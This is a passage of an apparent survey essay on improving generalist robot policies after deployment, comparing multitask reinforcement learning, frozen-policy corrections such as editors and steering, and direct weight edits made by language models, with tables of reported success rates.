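In the formula for the change in task B's loss, only the first term can reduce the loss. It does so when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, and it falls to zero once the policy has nothing left to learn about B. Sharing a policy therefore helps most when a robot is mediocre at many tasks, and least when it does nineteen tasks well and fails at the twentieth.

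Gradients from two tasks are likely to agree where the tasks share a movement. Just before the gripper grasps a cup or a shampoo bottle, the wrist camera shows two fingers and the edge of an object. A correction that makes the gripper wait until both fingers are past the edge would probably help with both. Lining up a juicer's lid is also much like lining up a shoebox's. But the overlap hurts performance where similar views call for different movements. For example, a grip firm enough for a full bottle will crush a paper cup.

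Some evidence suggests that recovery from mistakes carries over too. For the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the organisers supplied only successful demonstrations. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that their winning policy learned to pick up fallen objects after training on all 50 tasks together, although the demonstrations of single tasks didn't explicitly show this. They hypothesise that the variety of tasks exposed the policy to more situations, but they ran few controlled comparisons. They also added hand-written rules for some common failures, and the entry scored only 26% overall, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

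### How a fleet improves one policy

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy on 16 of AGIBOT's two-armed robots. Four robots restocked groceries, which involved four tasks: filling shelves, correcting misplaced items, loading a freezer and loading an open cooler. The other twelve worked three to a task, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. These jobs each take three to five minutes and have five to eight steps.

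Learning While Deploying (LWD) starts with imitation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on 337 hours of demonstrations. They then added 128 hours of attempts by older policies and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail, for 652.5 hours in all. About a third of this material shows failures. Imitating those would teach the robot to fail, so the next stage uses reinforcement learning to learn from them.

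In that stage, a second network called the critic learns to score a proposed action chunk by how likely it is to lead to success. The only reward is 1, at the end of a successful attempt. For a chunk in the middle of an attempt, the critic trains towards the target

y = r + γᴴ q(o′, ℓ)

where r is the reward earned during the chunk (usually 0), H is the number of commands in it (30), and γ is a discount of 0.9999 per command. The last factor, q, estimates the prospects from the next observation o′. It is a quantile of the scores for actions on record in that situation, so it can lean towards the better ones. If a chunk leaves the teapot steady and q is 0.8, the target is about 0.8. If the pot is slipping and q is 0.3, the target is about 0.3. Over many updates, a failure in the fourth minute lowers the score of the poor grasp that caused it in the first.

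The critic's scores then move the policy towards

π*(a | o, ℓ) ∝ πβ(a | o, ℓ) exp(Q(o, ℓ, a)/λ)

Here πβ is the imitation policy, Q is the critic's score, and λ controls how much the scores count. The new policy favours the high-scoring actions among those the imitation policy might take. An action with zero probability under πβ also has zero probability under the new policy, which keeps the new policy close to πβ.

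After this offline stage, the robots attempt the tasks, and an operator takes over when an attempt needs correcting. Each robot uploads the whole episode with a label for success or failure. Episodes from all eight tasks enter one shared buffer. A central learner trains on roughly equal amounts of new episodes and stored data, updating the critic and the policy's action expert while the backbone stays frozen. Every 50 training steps, it sends the new weights to all 16 robots, which load them between episodes. The online stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 hours of robot data.

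For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same imitation policy on about 60 hours of fleet data with HG-DAgger, which imitates successful runs and operators' corrections.

| Task | Imitation only | HG-DAgger | LWD, offline stage only | LWD, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf restocking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misplaced items | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freezer | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
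| Open cooler | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Gongfu tea | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cocktail | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Shoe packing | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The grocery scores are the share of attempts that succeeded. The scores for the long jobs are average credit per step, with half credit for a step that was imperfect or needed a retry. A score of 0.89 for tea therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the tea attempts succeeded.

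With both stages, LWD improved on the imitation policy in all eight tasks. HG-DAgger raised the average by nine points, but performance on the tea task got slightly worse. When Wang and colleagues ran LWD with a simpler method of estimating future success, the online stage also raised the average, from 0.84 to 0.88, but the score on the freezer task fell from 1.00 to 0.92. The tables don't include margins of error, so either drop may be due to chance.

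These results make it credible that a maker can improve all eight tasks in one network. It is less clear whether the tasks helped one another. The tea score may have risen only because three robots spent four hours making tea. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have had to train eight separate policies on the same data or test the shared policy on a ninth task, and they did neither.

Sharing among robots also differs from sharing among tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger fleet of up to 96 robots. When one fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It then trains more often on what the successful robots did next. On a phone-packaging task, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. Policies for five tasks reached between 93.3% and 99.2%,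 with 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. But only robots assigned to the same task share a policy, so someone who keeps one policy per task could pool data across a fleet in the same way.

### Tasks outside the training set

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. Each task was to pick up one kind of object in one simulated scene, such as a ladle in a particular kitchen. Their base policy, a version of π0.5 for the DROID setup, succeeded about 30% of the time. They trained it on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. The largest set had 12 kinds of object, each in 12 scenes. In each of ten rounds, the policy attempted every task 20 times, or 28,800 attempts in total for 144 tasks. They then tested it on familiar objects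 in new scenes and on six kinds of object absent from every training set.

After practice on a single task, the policy got worse at picking up the unseen objects and improved little in new scenes. Training on more tasks reversed this. With methods that use a critic, success rose above the base policy by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 on new objects. Imitating the policy's own successful attempts generalised much less. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, also found that reinforcement learning did better than imitating expert demonstrations, with 77% against 62% success in altered versions of a simulated environment.

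The kind of variety also mattered. Korniak and colleagues trained one policy on boxes in up to 16 scenes. It improved with boxes in other scenes but was barely better than the base policy with other objects. A policy trained on eight kinds of object, in one scene each, beat the base policy on both tests. Performance also tended to improve on objects that resembled the training objects. For example, success with forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which require a similar grasp.

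Training with OGPO, the critic-based method that changes the policy's weights, however, made the policy worse at picking up wine bottles. After training on 144 tasks, it succeeded only 12% of the time, well below the base policy. When Korniak and colleagues left the policy frozen and used a critic only to choose among its proposed actions, success reached 44%, so the weight changes probably caused the decline.

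In another comparison that supports this, Korniak and colleagues trained on successful attempts at 64 tasks, once updating the whole network and once updating only the action expert. Updating the whole network gave over 12 points more on the training tasks, but it left the policy 10.6 points below the base policy on unseen objects, compared with 2.2 points below when only the action expert was updated. AGIBOT may therefore have protected some untested abilities by freezing the backbone during the online stage.

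All of these tasks involve picking something up. On LIBERO, where the tasks have less in common, training on up to 64 of them didn't improve performance on the others, and imitating successful attempts caused substantial forgetting. Korniak and colleagues didn't try OGPO on LIBERO. Even on the training tasks, policies that specialised in one task did slightly better on average in the picking experiments, and their lead was larger on LIBERO.

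### One generalist against specialists

Ai and colleagues compared a single π0.7 model with specialists on 14 real tasks. For four of them (two kinds of laundry, espresso making and box building), the specialists were versions of the π∗0.6 model that Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned for one task each with reinforcement learning. π0.7 performed about as well as these specialists and completed more items per hour in box building and the harder laundry task. On six other tasks, including slicing a zucchini and replacing a bin bag, it came close to specialists trained by imitation. On the remaining four, which require memory, such as swapping mugs, it matched or outperformed the specialists.

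The specialists helped produce this result, however, because π0.7's training data included recordings from their reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without any recordings from evaluations of earlier models, it did worse on all four tasks they retested. π0.7 also has a newer design and richer prompts than the specialists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. A fairer test would compare π0.7 with copies of itself, each fine-tuned for one task. Physical Intelligence's work suggests that a company could combine the two approaches by training specialists to collect good data and then training one policy on all of it.

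An experiment with the training data gives better evidence that tasks help one another. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks that neither had seen, although both had the same amount of data. However, in a test on laundry, adding slower and poorer demonstrations could make the model worse if the prompts didn't label speed and quality. With the labels, the model kept improving as the dataset grew.

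### Losses inside an average

An owner cares about the tasks that the robot does in one home or factory, and average success can rise while success at those tasks falls. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) compares ten policies, each trained on one simulated task, with one policy trained on all ten. Joint training raised average success from 35.4% to 53.6%, but success fell by 31 points on a task with a can and a pot and by 11 points on moving a playing card. With ten tasks, a 31-point loss on one lowers the average by only 3.1 points, which gains on other tasks can easily offset. LA-Cond, a variant that adds a learned code for actions to the training, improved on all ten tasks, so joint training need not cause such losses.

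*VLA Foundry* (2026) reports that, on the same set of tasks, joint training beat single-task training for one model but did worse, by a statistically significant margin, for another. The jointly trained policy also did worse in the kitchen experiments with separate adapters. Whether joint training helps seems to depend on the network and the training method as much as on the tasks.

Results for reinforcement learning also differ. In *DyGRO-VLA* (2026), standard training on ten LIBERO tasks brought only marginal gains, and with 20 tasks the average success rate dropped sharply. The paper proposes a replacement for the standard method, which is a reason to emphasise this weakness. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one simulator changed results on a separate benchmark by less than 0.6 points. That small overall change is reassuring, but results on individual tasks could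 rise and fall without moving the average. Outside robotics, *Vero* (2026) found that training an image-and-text model on one type of task often left performance on other types unchanged or worse, and that mixing diverse tasks removed the harm.

Wang and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, *Learning from Fleet Experience* and *From Pixels to Tokens* all report results for each task, and Korniak and colleagues report them for each unseen object. Only Korniak and colleagues could have detected damage to a task that nobody was training, and they found such damage for the wine bottles.

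### A maker's fleet and an owner's robot

The favourable results come from training that covers many tasks at once. AGIBOT's learner had new episodes from all eight jobs and 652.5 hours of older data. The system in *SOP* gives every task an equal share of each update, even a task with no new problems, which makes it harder for a correction to one task to damage another. Within a task, new data make up between 20% and 80% of the examples, with a larger share when the policy predicts them badly.

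An owner at home can do little of this. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account, describes a hypothetical kitchen robot that has trained extensively in a laboratory and then moves into a house where the counter is slightly higher and the cocktail shaker is transparent. An owner who corrected its cocktail-making with a few dozen demonstrations would have no recordings of the other tasks to replay. Among the experiments described here, the single-task runs by Korniak and colleagues come closest to this situation because they used no stored data from other tasks. Those runs harmed performance on unseen objects. Repeating the 144-task version at home would take 28,800 attempts, or 20 days without a break at one attempt a minute, and someone would have to put the objects back each time.

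Some researchers still want robots to specialise. In a blog post from the University of Southern California, Zhang and Anwar argue that robots should start from generalist models and then learn from their own experience in the places where they work, because human labels and demonstrations can't keep up with the variety of real places. They report that one of their systems made robot policies five times better in an hour of practice. They also want developers to track performance on other tasks during such training, but concede that testing every task is infeasible.

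The owner could instead send the recordings to the maker, which can train on them alongside its other data. The next version would then include that correction and those from every other home. This works well for common problems, such as a gripper that slips on transparent plastic, but less well for preferences. If one household wants its glasses upside down in the cupboard and another wants them upright, a single policy can satisfy both only when something in its input, such as the instruction, distinguishes the two homes.

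## The case for leaving the trained weights alone

A policy πθ(a | o, ℓ) with frozen weights θ always responds the same way to a given image o and instruction ℓ, no matter how many corrections the owner asks for. A fix to the cup task that leaves θ alone therefore can't change how the network handles the towel task. Korniak and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to freeze the weights, because the robot picked up more wine bottles when a critic chose among a frozen policy's proposals than when training changed the weights.

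The owner then has to put the correction somewhere else. It can go into the policy's input, as a demonstration or as advice in words, or into a separate mechanism that adjusts the motion. The guarantee covers only the frozen network, but the robot's behavior also depends on what the owner has added.

### Showing the robot once

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a robot model that can attempt a new task after a single example. The model can use 30 seconds of recent input, called its context window. A person records a demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, either with a pair of handheld grippers or by operating the robot, and puts the recorded sensor data and movements into the window. The rest of the window holds the robot's current sensor data, and the model starts on the task immediately.

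With no weight update, Generalist's model succeeded 59% of the time on average over ten short, simple tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83% when Generalist updated the weights ten times on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. The updated models had far more data to learn from, and in some cases one demonstration in the context window did better than one to five updates. Generalist describes the skills learned from the context window as more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning.

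Deleting the recording restores the original policy exactly, but the robot loses the skill. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) points out that this kind of learning doesn't persist. The owner has to store each demonstration and load it again whenever the task comes up. Twenty demonstrations of three seconds each would take up a minute, twice the length of the window, so a robot with twenty jobs needs a way to choose which demonstrations to load.

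A demonstration might also affect the wrong job. Generalist put two recordings in the model's context window, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The model did one task and then the other, adding movements between them that neither recording contained. This is a convenient way to build longer tasks, but it also suggests that a recording left over from the last job could make the robot repeat that job. The company reports no test of this.

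Generalist does not report testing other tasks after the ten updates. It notes that the updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, but this was enough to teach the model a new task, so the small size of the change doesn't establish that the old tasks are safe. In the quadratic estimate of forgetting, the damage depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. The company also observed that models improvised more when they had received fewer updates, presumably because they stayed closer to their pretrained behaviour. If so, even brief training narrows what the model does.

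### Advice from a model that watches

A demonstration recorded in advance contains no information about what is going wrong halfway through a task. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reasoning model to monitor the robot and advise it in words. This model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, receives the user's request, recent camera images, and a table comparing the movements the policy commanded with those the hand made.

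The main experiments used Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator. Its five-billion-weight video module represents how the scene is likely to unfold, and a one-billion-weight action module turns this into motion. The researchers added a fixed offset, or drift, to every motion command, which kept pulling the hand off course. The drift was either the same in every episode or drawn at random for each one. They then compared several ways of using the agent's estimate of the drift on nine LIBERO tasks:

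| Use of the agent's estimate | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| Advice added to the instruction, policy untrained | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Advice given after training the policy to use it | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Estimate subtracted from the commands, policy untrained | 84% | 93% | 93% |

Adding advice to the prompt made the untrained policy perform worse, even when nothing was wrong with the robot. The policy seemed to react to the presence of extra text and ignore its meaning, because advice to push in the opposite direction changed the motion in the same way. It had learned to follow instructions that name a task, and advice like "push right, slightly" doesn't name one.

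Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained the policy to use the agent's advice about drift. They ran the policy under drift on 21 other tasks, subtracted the agent's estimate of the drift from each planned action, and used the corrected action as the training target. Because the policy could still learn to guess the correction from the images, they replaced the advice half the time with advice about a different drift and changed the target to match. The same scene then appeared with different advice and different correct actions. They trained only the action module and a few markers that separate the advice from the instruction. When both modules read the advice, the policy did no better than the original policy did without advice.

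RoboThink changes some of the weights by training the action module once, and after that the weights stay fixed whatever the agent advises. That training is an ordinary update to shared weights, and success without drift fell from 96% to 89%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues link the loss to false alarms from the agent. Each condition had at most 135 episodes, so the drop is at most about nine episodes. On 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, another simulator, the policy with the agent matched the original policy's 91% success without drift.

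The last row of the table supports the frozen-weights view better than RoboThink does. Subtracting the estimated drift from the untrained policy's commands worked about as well as training and changed no weights. An engineer can do this only after working out what form the fault takes and what each command means. Advice in words is more flexible. In tests with a downward force on the objects the robot was holding, advice raised success from 41% to 59%, and subtraction raised it to 56%.

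The agent can also correct the task itself without any training. Suppose the robot has started to fetch cream cheese and the user says "the milk". A new instruction alone often fails, because the policy has never had to start a task from the middle of another one. Given only the new instruction, Cosmos Policy, another video-based policy, completed the corrected task in just 20% of episodes. RoboThink first makes the robot run its commands backwards with the gripper open, then gives it the new instruction. With this procedure, the unmodified Cosmos Policy completed the task every time. These tests were in simulation. In a real kitchen, reversing the commands would return the arm to where it was but wouldn't undo a spill.

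A robot with an adviser also depends on how good the adviser is. Across ten agents, the robot's success under drift rose almost in line with the accuracy of the agent's estimates. Zhang, Jin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a better agent improves the robot without retraining. But a new version of the agent could also change how the robot moves in every task, even though the policy's weights stay the same. The robot also stands still for about eight seconds during each call to the agent.

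### A small network that corrects the actions

Another option is to let the frozen policy plan as usual and have a second network adjust its plan. Engineers usually train one such network per task. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, asked whether many tasks could share one, which they call an editor. The frozen base policy proposes a short chunk of actions, B. The editor takes the camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and B, written together as c, and the robot carries out

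A = B + Δφ(c)

where φ stands for the editor's weights and Δφ(c) is its correction. If the correction is zero, the robot does exactly what the base policy proposed. The part of the editor that runs on the robot takes up only 22.7 megabytes.

Huang and colleagues trained the editor by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task and a separate critic for each training task. In one version, the editor minimises

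−w Q(A) + β · (mean squared difference between A and B)

The first term favours actions that the critic Q scores highly, with weight w, and the second penalises large departures from the base policy's plan, with β set to 5. A second version outputs the whole action A directly, under the same penalty. A third replaces the penalty with a cap on the size of the correction.

The base policy had trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks. The editors trained on 112 of those tasks, and Huang and colleagues tested the editors on the other 18. For each task, they ran 100 pairs of attempts from matching starting positions, one with the base policy alone and one with an editor added. A pair is *rescued* if only the edited policy succeeds, *kept* if both succeed, *harmed* if only the base policy succeeds, and *still failed* if neither does. The base policy's success rate is therefore kept plus harmed, the edited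 policy's is rescued plus kept, and the gain is rescued minus harmed.

| Editor trained on 112 tasks | Success | Rescued | Kept | Harmed | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole action, penalty | 57.6% | 40.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 36.2% |
| Correction, penalty | 53.7% | 35.2% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 41.4% |
| Correction, cap | 50.0% | 36.8% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 39.8% |
| No editor, second run of the base | 23.6% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 74.4% |

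Success on the 18 tasks rose from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, although no editor was trained on them. It rose from 19% to about 94% on the 112 training tasks. The last row compares the base policy with itself and shows that about 2% of attempts count as harmed by chance.

The 23.3% starting point makes the gain look larger than it would be in normal use. In these experiments the base policy replanned after every five actions. When it replanned after every eight, as its designers intended, it succeeded 41.2% of the time on the same tasks. The editors still scored higher than that, but by 7 to 17 points instead of 27 to 34.

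Measuring harm as a share of all attempts also makes it look smaller than it would to an owner. The editor with the lowest harm spoiled 88 of 1,800 attempts, or 4.9%. But the base policy had succeeded in only 420 of the 1,800, so the editor spoiled 21% of those successes. The same calculation gives about 27% for the whole-action editor and 44% for the capped one.

Most of the gain came on tasks the base policy rarely completed. On the nine tasks where it succeeded at most 7% of the time, the editors raised success by 31 to 42 percentage points and did almost no harm. On the five tasks where it succeeded at least half the time, the editors with a penalty raised success by 15 to 18 points on average, while the capped editor lowered it by 2. Here too, some losses don't show in the averages. Two of the three editors cut success at putting wine on a cabinet from 55% to between 22% and 24%.

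When Huang and colleagues halved every correction at run time, harm fell for all three editors and success rose by 3 to 9 points. They also replaced each editor's corrections with its average correction over the training tasks, applied in every situation. The capped editor did nearly as well as before, which suggests that it had mostly learned one fixed adjustment for a fault that recurs across tasks. The other two lost 12 and 18 points, so their corrections depended more on what the robot was doing.

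### What a narrow editor does to other tasks

An owner who wants to fix two tasks would naturally train an editor on those two. When Huang and colleagues did this with the capped design, success reached 93.5% on those two tasks but fell on the 18 others, from 23.3% with the base policy alone to 1.0%. With the other two designs, success on those 18 tasks fell to 5.4% and 19.7%.

The same pattern appeared in RoboTwin, where a different base policy controlled two arms. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1%. On 12 other tasks, success fell from 71.0% to 25.2%. Across 600 attempts at those tasks, the editor turned 25 failures into successes and 300 successes into failures. The base policy had placed a pair of shoes correctly in 98% of attempts. With the editor, it never did, and it could no longer stack three bowls or open a microwave. Success at pressing a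 stapler, a much simpler movement, fell only from 90% to 86%. In a repeat on the same 12 tasks, halving the editor's corrections raised success from 26.5% to 33.5%, still far below the base policy's 68.7%.

The editor didn't change the base policy's weights, so removing it would restore the robot's ability to place shoes, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. But while the editor is running, the robot fails just as it would if the policy had lost that ability.

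The interference comes back because all tasks share the editor's weights, φ. A training step that improves the correction for task A also changes Δφ(c) on task B, just as a step on θ would change the policy there. If the base policy already does B well, the safest correction on B is zero, but an editor that is never trained on B gets no signal to keep its correction at zero. The same problem affects any added part that tasks share, whether it is an editor or an adviser.

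The 112-task editors responded to what the robot saw but practically ignored the instruction, which could have helped them tell tasks apart. When Huang and colleagues gave each editor the instruction for a different task, while the base policy kept the right one, the editor's corrections changed by only 0.03% to 0.05% of their size on average, and success changed by at most 1.7 points. Freezing the editor's camera images at the first frame lowered success by 11 to 16 points. If an editor trained on cups behaves the same way, it will also adjust the robot's grip on a similar-looking bowl.

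Training the editor on more tasks reduces the damage. After training on two tasks, the capped editor harmed 22.8% of attempts on the 18 tasks. That fell to 16.5% after training on 16 tasks and 10.2% after 112. This helps a maker with a simulator and a long list of tasks more than an owner who wants to fix one problem with cups.

### Switching the correction off

The owner could instead run the editor only for the task it was trained on:

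A = B + g(ℓ) Δφ(c)

The switch g(ℓ) is 1 when the instruction is for that task and 0 otherwise. With the switch at 0, the robot carries out the base policy's plan unchanged, so the 12 RoboTwin tasks would have stayed at the base policy's success rate. This arrangement applies the one-adapter-per-task approach to the policy's output and has the same drawbacks, including the need to recognise the task. It also gives up the large gains that the broadly trained editors made on the 18 tasks absent from their training. It doesn't prevent harm within a task either. On its own four tasks, the RoboTwin editor rescued 120 of 800 attempts and harmed 44.

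A finer switch would apply a correction only at moments when it is likely to help. Huang and colleagues tried weakening the correction when the scene looked unlike the training scenes, limiting unusually large corrections, and weakening corrections when the three editors disagreed. None of these rules clearly beat shrinking all corrections uniformly by the same average amount.

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CereVLA*, built a more elaborate switch for a similar network that learns its corrections from expert demonstrations. Without the switch, the network turned 13.25% of the frozen SmolVLA policy's LIBERO-10 attempts from failures into successes and 13.00% from successes into failures. The overall success rate barely changed, from 46.25% to 46.50%, even though more than a quarter of the attempts ended differently.

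CereVLA adds a veto over corrections to the base policy's actions. One model predicts whether the correction would bring the gripper or object closer to its goal than the base policy's action would, and a classifier predicts whether corrections over five actions tend to help in that situation. If both predictions are against the correction, the robot carries out the base policy's action, and the system decides again at the next step. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the veto reduced harm from 5.5% to 3.2% of attempts, but rescues also fell, from 6.5% to 4.4%, so the net gain over the base policy rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 points. The veto helped SmolVLA more, raising its average over two suites from 59.3% to 64.0%. The veto also needs a task label and a hand-written measure of progress for each stage of a task, so an engineer has to prepare it for every task.

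### Steering a frozen policy toward an object

Redirecting a robot is enough to fix some failures. For example, a robot may be able to pick up a fork but keep reaching for the cup next to it. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) steers a frozen policy toward the right object. A person clicks on the object in the camera image, or a model that reads images and text points to it, and the system converts that point into a position in the room.

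In each of the rounds that turn random noise into an action chunk, the method adds

h ← h + Σ αₖbₖ

where h is the action expert's internal representation of the chunk, each bₖ is a fixed direction, and αₖ is its strength. Gökmen and colleagues found 64 directions in advance from existing demonstrations. They searched for offsets that each changed the planned motion in a consistent way across scenes and differed from one another, then measured where each one moved the gripper. When the robot runs, two optimisation steps choose the strengths that bring the planned end of the movement close to the target. Other researchers steer through internal features that stand for ideas such as speed, which requires knowing what those features mean.

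The steering makes some of the policy's possible actions more likely and others less likely. An action with zero probability stays at zero, so steering can't teach the robot a movement it never learned. It can redirect a reach, but the policy still has to close the gripper properly.

The following success rates are for π0.5 in simulation, where the simulator supplied the correct target:

| Test | Base policy | Steered |
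|---|---|---|
| 62 tasks the policy usually fails | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 26.6% | 45.6% |
| Changed goals | 26.0% | 52.1% |
| Objects with a changed appearance | 86.5% | 73.2% |
| Reworded instructions | 96.4% | 84.1% |

Steering helped where the policy had been reaching for the wrong thing. In the last two tests the policy was usually right already, and pushing it toward the correct target lowered success by 12 to 13 points, a risk Gökmen and colleagues acknowledge. Average success over the last four rows still rose from 58.9% to 63.8%.

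On a real Franka arm, the score over ten tasks rose from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counted as half. An author scored the trials knowing which method was running, but the gap is large. The score for putting a fork and spoon on a plate fell from 100% in three trials to 75% in four, too few trials to rule out chance.

A person can also steer the robot with direction keys. When nobody presses a key, the robot follows its own plan, so the steering lasts only as long as someone thinks the robot needs it. This avoids losing performance on tasks that were going well, provided a person is watching and presses the right key in time.

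### When the maker replaces the base policy

An owner who leaves the weights alone still has to decide what to do when the maker releases a better version, because an editor, like an adapter, is tied to the policy it was trained with. If the new version no longer closes the gripper too early, the old editor may still delay the grip and make it close too late. Gökmen and colleagues learned a new set of steering directions for each policy. Learning them for one version of π0.5 took about two hours on eight graphics processors.

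Corrections made through the input are easier to keep when the model is replaced. RoboThink's method of undoing a movement and rewriting the instruction worked with two different policies. A recorded demonstration isn't tied to one set of weights either, so an owner could show it to the next version, though the new model might copy it differently. The owner would still have to supply the recording every time. Making the fix permanent without an extra component would mean changing the weights.

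## The case for editing the weights directly

To fix a fault permanently without running an extra component, an engineer can work out which weights cause it and write new values into them. This takes no demonstrations or gradient steps. Because the engineer chooses which weights to change, they can sometimes also prove that other behaviour will stay the same, which no training method offers. In November 2026 several teams tried this on robot policies, using a language model for most of the work.

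### From outdated facts to weight-space programming

Direct editing began with language models, whose knowledge goes out of date. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) gave the example of three models that still named Theresa May as Britain's prime minister. Their remedy was memory-based, whereas Meng and colleagues, in two papers from 2022 and 2023, calculated new weights. They treated a layer of the network as a lookup table, in which the activations that represent a subject are the key and what the layer adds in response is the value. A formula then gives a small weight change that attaches a new value to that key. This edit is called closed-form because a single calculation produces it.

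*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) describes what it calls weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights, reasons about what they compute and writes new ones. In the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a network that drove a simulated car. It also changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

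Astra's edit let Qwen use mathematical ability it already had, without teaching it any new mathematics. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that 93% of Qwen's answers had hit the length limit because the model kept repeating the same lines. The repetition shifted its activations in a consistent direction, and Astra changed two layers to push them the other way. On another small model that rarely got stuck, Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics.

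People disagree about how much the language model understands. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could have done all of the work. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that some of the eight experiments cover thousands of trials and others only three or four toy problems. Barry replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with calculations that took about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a successful edit by search rather than understanding. Someone who only wants the fault gone may not care, but the difference matters for side effects, because the only evidence for an edit found by trial and error comes from the situations that were tried.

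An edit can also be very imprecise. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes repairs to a policy for a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Claude turned one unit of the network into a detector of the car's direction and wired it to push the car in that direction, which builds momentum. In four of five attempts, it also zeroed the output weights of the other 63 units. That replaces the policy with a hand-written rule, which is fine for a network with one task but would ruin a generalist policy. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of editing, concludes that language models still can't patch a network precisely enough to avoid damaging its other behavior.

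### Moving 65 words

In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) report the cleanest result on a robot policy. They used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for LIBERO, which could do its tasks but had trouble with unfamiliar wording. The policy turned on the stove when given the usual instruction, but picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

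A VLA first splits an instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in an embedding table. The table in π0.5 has 257,152 rows, one per token, each with 2,048 numbers. Everything the network computes about the word "cooker" starts from that word's row.

Astra received the weights, a workspace for calculations and 50 requests to try things out in the simulator. It could not train the policy or change the instructions. It looked for words that led to the wrong behaviour and moved their rows toward words the policy already handled:

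E′ᵢ = (1 − α)Eᵢ + αT

Here Eᵢ is the old row, T is the target word's row or the average of several such rows, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 1. The row for "cooker" became identical to the row for "stove". The row for "deposit" moved three quarters of the way to "put", and the row for "dairy" moved halfway to the average of "cheese", "milk" and "butter". Astra did not change the rows of any tokens that occur in LIBERO's standard instructions. In the most successful of three separate sessions, it changed 65 rows, less than 0.004% of the policy's weights.

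Zhang, Wang and Lin then tested the policy on 765 paraphrased instructions that Astra had not seen. Success rose from 86.3% to 92.0%; the edits fixed 48 failures and broke four successes. The other two sessions changed 18 and 20 rows and reached 89.4% and 88.0%. Moving the same 65 rows equally far in random directions gave 85.2%, so the gain came from the choice of target words. Most of the gain was on the hardest paraphrases, which replace the names of objects and actions with descriptions. Success on those rose from 59.8% to 78.2%, compared with a rise from 94.1% to 96.1% on the others.

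### What the edit cannot affect

Of the 765 instructions, 335 contained at least one edited token, and success on these rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. On the remaining 430, not a single outcome changed. A shortened version of the researchers' argument explains why. The policy's action is

a = F(o, E[I(ℓ)], z)

where o stands for the camera images, I(ℓ) is the list of tokens in the instruction ℓ, E[I(ℓ)] is the set of rows the policy looks up for them, and z is the random noise that the action expert starts from. F is the rest of the network, which the edit doesn't touch. If no token in ℓ has an edited row, then E′[I(ℓ)] = E[I(ℓ)]. Every input to F is the same as before, so the action is the same too.

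This guarantee holds for every possible image and any number of untested instructions. It is the strongest in the literature on changing a shared policy's weights, and it requires no old data. It covers only the network's response to a fixed input, not a whole run of the robot, because small differences in how the simulator draws a scene can still change the outcome.

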